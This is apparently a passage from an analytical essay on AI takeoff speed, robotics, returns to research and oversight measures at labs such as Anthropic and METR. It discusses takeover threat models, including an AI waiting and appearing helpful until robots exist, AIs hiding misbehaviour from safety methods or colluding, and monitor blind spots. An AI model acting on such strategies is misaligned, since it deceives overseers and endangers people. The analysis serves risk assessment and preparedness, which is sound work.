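How much later depends on which view of takeoff is right. To compare the views, Cotra supposes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make each calendar year.

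On the fast view, physical technology would make little extra progress until AI software had raced ahead. The resulting AI would then need only months, weeks or days to create technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, physical technology would start to speed up before AI could do all the science, because automating physical production is part of what drives the takeoff. Cotra suspects most people who doubt the danger expect neither, and think automated science would speed up physical technology only modestly.

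What matters for the no-body objection is how long AIs would go on needing people after reaching takeover capability:

time people stay necessary = time until AIs are self-sufficient − time until takeover capability

The numbers below are invented, and count from the start of takeoff.

| Takeoff | Takeover capability | Self-sufficiency | Time people stay necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year |
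| Rapid, with robots spreading at an ordinary pace | 6 months | 6 years | 5½ years |
| Rapid, with AIs making the rest of the build-out ten times as fast | 6 months | About 1 year | About 6½ months |

In the gradual case, companies and armies have spent five years buying machines by the time AIs could win a fight. Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, and a country whose rivals were automating their armies would find it hard to hold back. The objection that AI has no body is true at the start of this takeoff, when AIs are too weak to take over anyway, but it has lost most of its force by the time they are strong enough. People would at least have had years to see it weakening. They could decide to keep human crews in power stations, for instance, although Binder expects that if a state banned the robots, factories would move to neighbouring countries.

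In a rapid takeoff driven by software, AIs become capable of takeover while there are still few robots, so an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. But an AI that wanted to take over might do best to wait and be helpful, since companies that expected to make money from robots would build them without being threatened. An AI that found a way to rule through people would not have to wait for robots.

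The rapid case loses its advantage if AIs can make the rest of the build-out more than 5½ times as fast, because people would then be necessary for less time than in the gradual case, where they are necessary for a year.

### Whether better research would quickly produce better machines

Inventing something usually takes experiments as well as thinking. If 1% of a century's research consists of experiments that AIs can't speed up, the century's progress takes at least a year, however fast AIs do the rest, and if the share is 10%, it takes at least ten years. To make centuries of progress within months, as on Cotra's fast view, AIs would have to avoid nearly all the slow experiments or run a great many at once. But they may not need centuries of progress to stop depending on people. If 20 years of ordinary progress would produce a good enough robot, and 10% of the work can't be sped up, AIs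 could develop that robot in little more than two years.

Better researchers also need fewer experiments. If an engineer needs 20 versions of a robot hand to get it right, and each takes three weeks to make and test, the work takes over a year. An AI that needed only five versions would finish in under four months.

Training robots is a useful test of how far thinking can replace experience. According to City News Service, a model trained only in simulation scores between 30 and 60, and practice in the real world raises that to about 80. A success rate above 98% requires data from a working production line, with its oil stains and changing light. A good general model would need tens of millions of hours of data from real robots, but only about 500,000 hours are available.

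How quickly people could overcome this obstacle depends on how many robots are at work. A new training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi expects its 40 robots to provide a little over 90 hours of data a day. At that rate, collecting 20 million hours would take about 600 years. If the 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted each recorded 2,000 hours of useful work a year, they would reach 20 million hours in a little over three months. In a gradual takeoff, people would probably solve this problem before AIs became very capable. In a rapid one, AIs would first have to get the robots into workplaces, unless they could learn from far less data, as Cotra expects.

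Once AIs had a good robot design, somebody would still have to build the robots. Going from 100,000 useful robots to 20 million takes between seven and eight doublings, which is more than seven years if the number doubles every year. AIs could do it sooner by having existing car and electronics factories switch to making robots, which is how Binder gets tens of millions within a few years. But that depends on the factories' owners and workers, who could refuse. Waiting for concrete to set and machines to arrive also takes up a much larger share of the time in building a factory than experiments do in research, so a 5½-fold speed-up is harder to achieve in construction.

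Very small machines that copy themselves could avoid the need for factories. Bacteria can double within hours, so such machines are physically possible, and Cotra suggests that AIs might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop something partly biological. She doesn't think anyone can show that this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that clever enough AIs would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it could take decades to develop. Their disagreement hasn't been tested, because no AI is yet far better than people at research in the physical sciences. If Cotra's faster timeline for these machines is right, AI's lack of a body could stop protecting people within months of AI surpassing them.

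## Which measurements would show how much each objection protects

Seven quantities largely decide how much protection the three objections describe, and researchers have started to measure some of them.

| Quantity | Objection it bears on | Protection is stronger if | Protection is weaker if | Who measures it, and how well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) when chips are limited | Warning signs and balance of power | r is well below 1 | r is above 1 | Forethought and others, from past data; estimates fall on both sides of 1 |
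| Capability step between model generations | Warning signs | Several models come between the first bad sign and takeover capability | One step could skip that stage | Epoch AI and developers, fairly well for tasks with checkable answers |
| Delay between internal and public knowledge | Warning signs | Outsiders learn within weeks | Outsiders learn after months | METR, at Anthropic only |
| Lag between developers | Balance of power | The lag is shorter than capability's doubling time | The leader doubles several times within the lag | Epoch AI, AISI and others, well for public models |
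| How alike different developers' AIs are in their failures | Balance of power | They fail on different things | They fail on the same things | Scattered experiments |
| Response time | Warning signs | It is shorter than the time left | It is longer | Nobody regularly; investigators reconstruct it after incidents |
| Essential physical work that still needs people | No body | Many tasks need many people | A few volunteers or captives would be enough | The IFR counts robots, which is only indirect evidence |

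### Returns to research when chips are limited

If r is high, people would have less time to respond to a warning, and a given lag would produce a wider capability gap. The relevant r is for a company whose AI researchers multiply while its chips stay the same, and no such company has existed. Researchers and chips have increased together, so it is hard to tell from past data how much each contributed.

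OpenAI's growth gives an idea of how much this matters. From 2022 to 2025, its yearly spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If compute makes up two-thirds of the input to research and staff one-third, total input grew by:

3.7^(2/3) × 2.3^(1/3) ≈ 3.2 times a year

Efficiency grew almost as fast as input, so r was just under 1. But if the supply of chips had stayed fixed, only staff, a third of the input, could have grown, and r would have been about 0.3. Each doubling of efficiency would then take more than four times as long as the one before, and the feedback loop would stop almost at once.

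Tadepalli's formula gives labour 55% of the weight instead of a third, which raises r to nearly 0.6. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, after allowing for the shortage of chips but also for AIs getting smarter. Progress would slow down at the first value and speed up at the second, and much of the difference between them comes from untested assumptions.

The weights might also change as AIs take over. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the worry that thinking and compute are complements, so that adding more and more AI researchers without more chips eventually achieves little. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with this property. If the two inputs start out equally important, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up software progress by at most:

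0.5^(1/ρ)

ρ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more easily thinking can replace chips. A study of American manufacturing suggests a ρ of about −0.4 for workers and machines. The same value in AI research would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, while a ρ of −0.2 would limit it to 32 times. AI research may not resemble manufacturing, though. Even a sixfold speed-up would shorten a four-year takeoff to eight months.

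Experiments could narrow this range better than more past data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how much each team improves its software. It could also test how many methods developed on small models still work on large ones. If most do, AIs could make a lot of progress with few chips. Researchers could change only the training data to measure how much software progress comes from better data. The main difficulty is cost, since testing a method at the largest scale means training one of the largest models. Only a few companies can afford that, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves.

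*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, posted in January 2026, lists findings that would make its author expect software alone to drive a rapid takeoff and says how much weight each deserves.

| Finding | Weight | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limit | Strong | Too early to tell, because leading companies are still adding chips quickly |
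| A good trial shows that gains from research labour compound | Strong | No decisive trial |
| Groups with few chips keep making large contributions to AI software | Strong | Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders, but partly by copying |
| A company makes up for having less compute with talent | Medium | Anthropic was the example, but it has since bought far more compute |
| AI greatly speeds up coding | Weaker | It has happened |

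The author gives coding little weight because they expect research taste (good judgement about which ideas to try) to be the main constraint once AIs do all the research. The closest thing to the trial in the second row was an analysis of past data from several fields of software. Its estimates of r ranged from below 1 to above 1 in every field except programs that solve logic problems.

The author would also check whether doubling times inside companies are getting shorter, but warns that faster growth in compute for experiments could shorten them too. Tadepalli raises the same problem with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled. The author expected some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. If takeoff starts before then, people will have to choose how to respond before they know r.

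### How large the steps are, and how late the public sees them

A warning sign is most useful if people can study several models between the first one that misbehaves and the first that could take over. If the two are K months of progress apart at the old pace, and each new model adds s months of progress, developers will train about K/s models on the way. With K at 24 months, as in the earlier example, six-month steps would give people four models to learn from, including the one that could take over. With a single 24-month step, the next model after the first warning could already take over.

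*Over eight months of progress in two* examines an unusually large step. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's capability index in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. Both scores were read off a graph. The post estimates that a gain of eight points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up implies that the gain would have taken 8.6 months at the earlier pace. Steps of that size would leave fewer than three models in the example.

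A single step can't establish a trend, but the best score on Epoch AI's index has also grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

These indexes track some abilities better than others. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions, so the steps may be larger on popular benchmarks than elsewhere, including in some skills a takeover would need.

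Tests also can't measure how large the next improvement is once a model can do their hardest tasks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours on METR's test of task length, which was about as much as METR could measure without writing new tasks.

The size of a step matters less to the public if people hear about the model months later. METR's November reports give one measurement of this delay. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, a delay of nearly four months. At the doubled pace, that is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

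People outside the companies can look for indirect signs. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers benchmark results, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute. If AI software improved much faster than the supply of chips grew, each chip could do more valuable work, and companies might pay more to rent it. Rental prices are harder to hide than a model, but ordinary demand for AI also raises them. The January list notes that existing transparency laws largely don't require companies to disclose the evidence that would settle the matter, and suggests that future laws should.

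### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

To measure AI's share of its research, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's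 research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

A steady rise in this share could come with a sudden rise in speed. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AIs do their share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The work as a whole then goes 1/(1 − share) times as fast:

| Share AIs do without help | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
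| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first 50% of tasks only doubles the speed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Chip shortages would keep the real figures much lower. But anyone using the index to judge how much time is left would need to know both how many tasks still require people and which ones.

Measuring oversight helps show whether anyone would notice a warning sign. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A slower system checked records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review. People looked at about 50 of these. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its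 AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two records per thousand, so people saw roughly one record in one or two million.

The low rate of blocked decisions is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the bad ones. Anthropic could check this by telling some agents to attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor misses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track attempts by AIs to subvert the research process and review how well their oversight worked. Even a good monitor would not solve the harder problem of interpreting alarms correctly. OpenAI's staff saw several alarms before July's break-in and misunderstood them.

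Anthropic's last measure is the share of its AI research compute that goes to safety work. In one week in July, that share was about 6%, or 12% counting only research that AIs carried out. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research needs people more than chips. METR's planned check did not go ahead, so the figures come only from Anthropic.

More safety research could shorten the technical part of a response, but devoting a higher percentage of research to safety doesn't guarantee this. Chan and colleagues suggest that AIs may speed up safety research less than other AI research because safety results are harder to measure. If an AI hides its misbehaviour, a failed safety method can appear to work.

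Other companies could publish the same measures, though there is no standard method yet. Anthropic also acknowledges that having AIs evaluate the work of AIs is risky. If a model overstated how much people still contributed, the index would hide the decline in human contribution that it is meant to measure.

### METR's criticism, and evaluators inside companies

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

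Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

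Five people first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but noted that contacting only the people with worrying answers could bias the result. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

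METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. It suggested tracking software efficiency and research spending, which might reveal a speedup earlier than a survey would. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports of it automating an important science. Evidence from public use is available only after a model's release, and months of it are informative only while models improve slowly. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had already introduced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

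A threshold can also be crossed too late if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration had been whether AI alone doubled the overall pace of its progress. Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated that this might require AI to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive, because research also depends on compute. But people would have to respond to the whole speed-up, including the part that came from buying more compute, which the threshold doesn't count. If compute grew eightfold meanwhile, Anthropic's research could be going about five times as fast by the time AI alone had doubled its pace.

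Better access for outsiders could reduce both problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers and office space, though they can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, although it could have vetoed those in the May review. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR may criticise these publicly without revealing what was redacted.

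Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to an AI company should do this work. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company could end it when outsiders most needed access.

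Evaluators who work on site at an AI company could learn about a new model within days instead of months. But they can't order a shutdown, so the public gains time only if the evaluators can quickly tell someone who has that authority.

### Measurements that hardly anyone takes

Neither Anthropic's measures nor ordinary benchmark scores show how alike different companies' AIs are. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the dangerous actions in a test. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action only 1% of the time, but if their mistakes are identical, both will miss the same 10% and the second model adds no protection. Testers could measure this overlap by giving models from different developers the same cases and publishing which ones each model missed. This would reveal shared blind spots, but not whether the models would collude if they had something to gain.

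Companies and governments can also measure response time before a disaster. A company could stage a false incident without warning its security team, then time how long the team takes to understand it and find every running copy of the model. Governments could test how quickly officials reach someone with the authority to order a shutdown. For now, the best figures come from the real incident at OpenAI, which took about 55 days just to understand. Drills would probably show shorter response times than a real emergency, because nobody would be defending a product or fearing a lawsuit.

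Counting robots is a poor way to find out what physical work AIs still need people to do. An operator could keep everyone out of a data centre for a month and record how much of it kept running. A power company could run a similar test on a plant it could do without for a while. Both should also count the people able to do the work that still needed humans.

### What only takeoff can show

Before takeoff, people can measure lags, shared failures, response times and dependence on human workers, though the results will go out of date. They can't yet measure r for AIs that do all the research, or how large the steps between models will be at that stage.

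Smooth progress in the past is weak evidence about either. People produced it, with AI's help only recently, while the number of researchers and chips grew over years. The usual formula for r comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, effort could grow a thousandfold within a few years or less. We can also infer little from past progress about how hard it will be to find ideas that nobody has looked for yet.

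One commenter on the January list goes further and argues that a software-only takeoff might depend on something that AIs can increase but people barely can. AIs might learn to produce good designs from very few experiments, or quickly develop theories that would have taken people a thousand years. Studying human researchers would then be as little help in predicting the speed of takeoff as studying the years before COVID-19 existed would be in predicting how fast it would spread.

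The list's author replied that the first AI researchers may work much like a large human workforce, especially if people still manage them. In that case, the loop is less likely to start if adding researchers doesn't produce compounding gains today. The commenter answered that if one model fails to start the loop, that shows only that this model wasn't good enough, and the next one might be.

The author is probably right about the start of takeoff, when people still set the direction, and METR's study of Anthropic already provides evidence about this. The commenter's argument is stronger later, but it is hard to disprove because someone could always say that the missing ability will appear in the next model. Still, each model generation without an explosion should lower the odds of one somewhat, especially if AIs are by then doing nearly all the research.

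So for a while, people must prepare without knowing r. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, concludes that the possibility of extreme risks from automated AI research justifies preparing now, although the experts disagreed about how likely those risks were. Drills and agreed shutdown powers would be useful in a fast or slow takeoff, so governments needn't wait for a better estimate of r.

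### Measures that help one objection and weaken another

If the American government merged the leading AI companies into one national project, officials could see warning signs as soon as the developers did, and one person could order a shutdown without waiting for a new law. In the earlier example, where AI improves at three times the old pace and a nine-month response comes a month late, shortening the response to five months would leave three months to spare.

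The merger would also remove the leader's closest rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are now roughly level, but after the merger the nearest developers outside the project would probably be Chinese and several months behind. Inside the project, the AIs checking each other might all be copies of one model.

The officials who could order a shutdown would also have the most to gain from keeping the lead. Chan and colleagues warn that automating research could by itself leave decisions about dangerous AI to a handful of people with few checks on them. A single project would make that more likely. The merger would remove less protection in a rapid takeoff, where rivals a few months behind might be too weak to help. In a gradual takeoff, it would remove useful rivals to save time that people might not need.

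Publishing powerful models has roughly the opposite effects. It keeps more developers close to the leader and gives victims tools to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. More people would use the models, so outsiders would see more of the failures. But criminals would have the same tools, and nobody can recall a published model, so a government that understood the warning might have no way to switch the AI off.

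Whether that makes an attack more likely to succeed depends partly on whether defenders can use the models first. Chan and colleagues mention an old dispute over whether the spread of nuclear weapons helped keep the peace through deterrence, as the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued. Deterrence would probably work less well against an escaped AI, which has no cities to threaten and may be hard to identify.

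Publishing better measurements involves a trade-off. McCandlish fears, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, that the details Anthropic removed from METR's report would help rivals go faster. If so, publishing them might let those rivals catch up, which would help the balance of power but leave everyone less time to respond to a warning. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials. That would keep the details from competitors, but the public would have to trust auditors whom the companies currently choose themselves.
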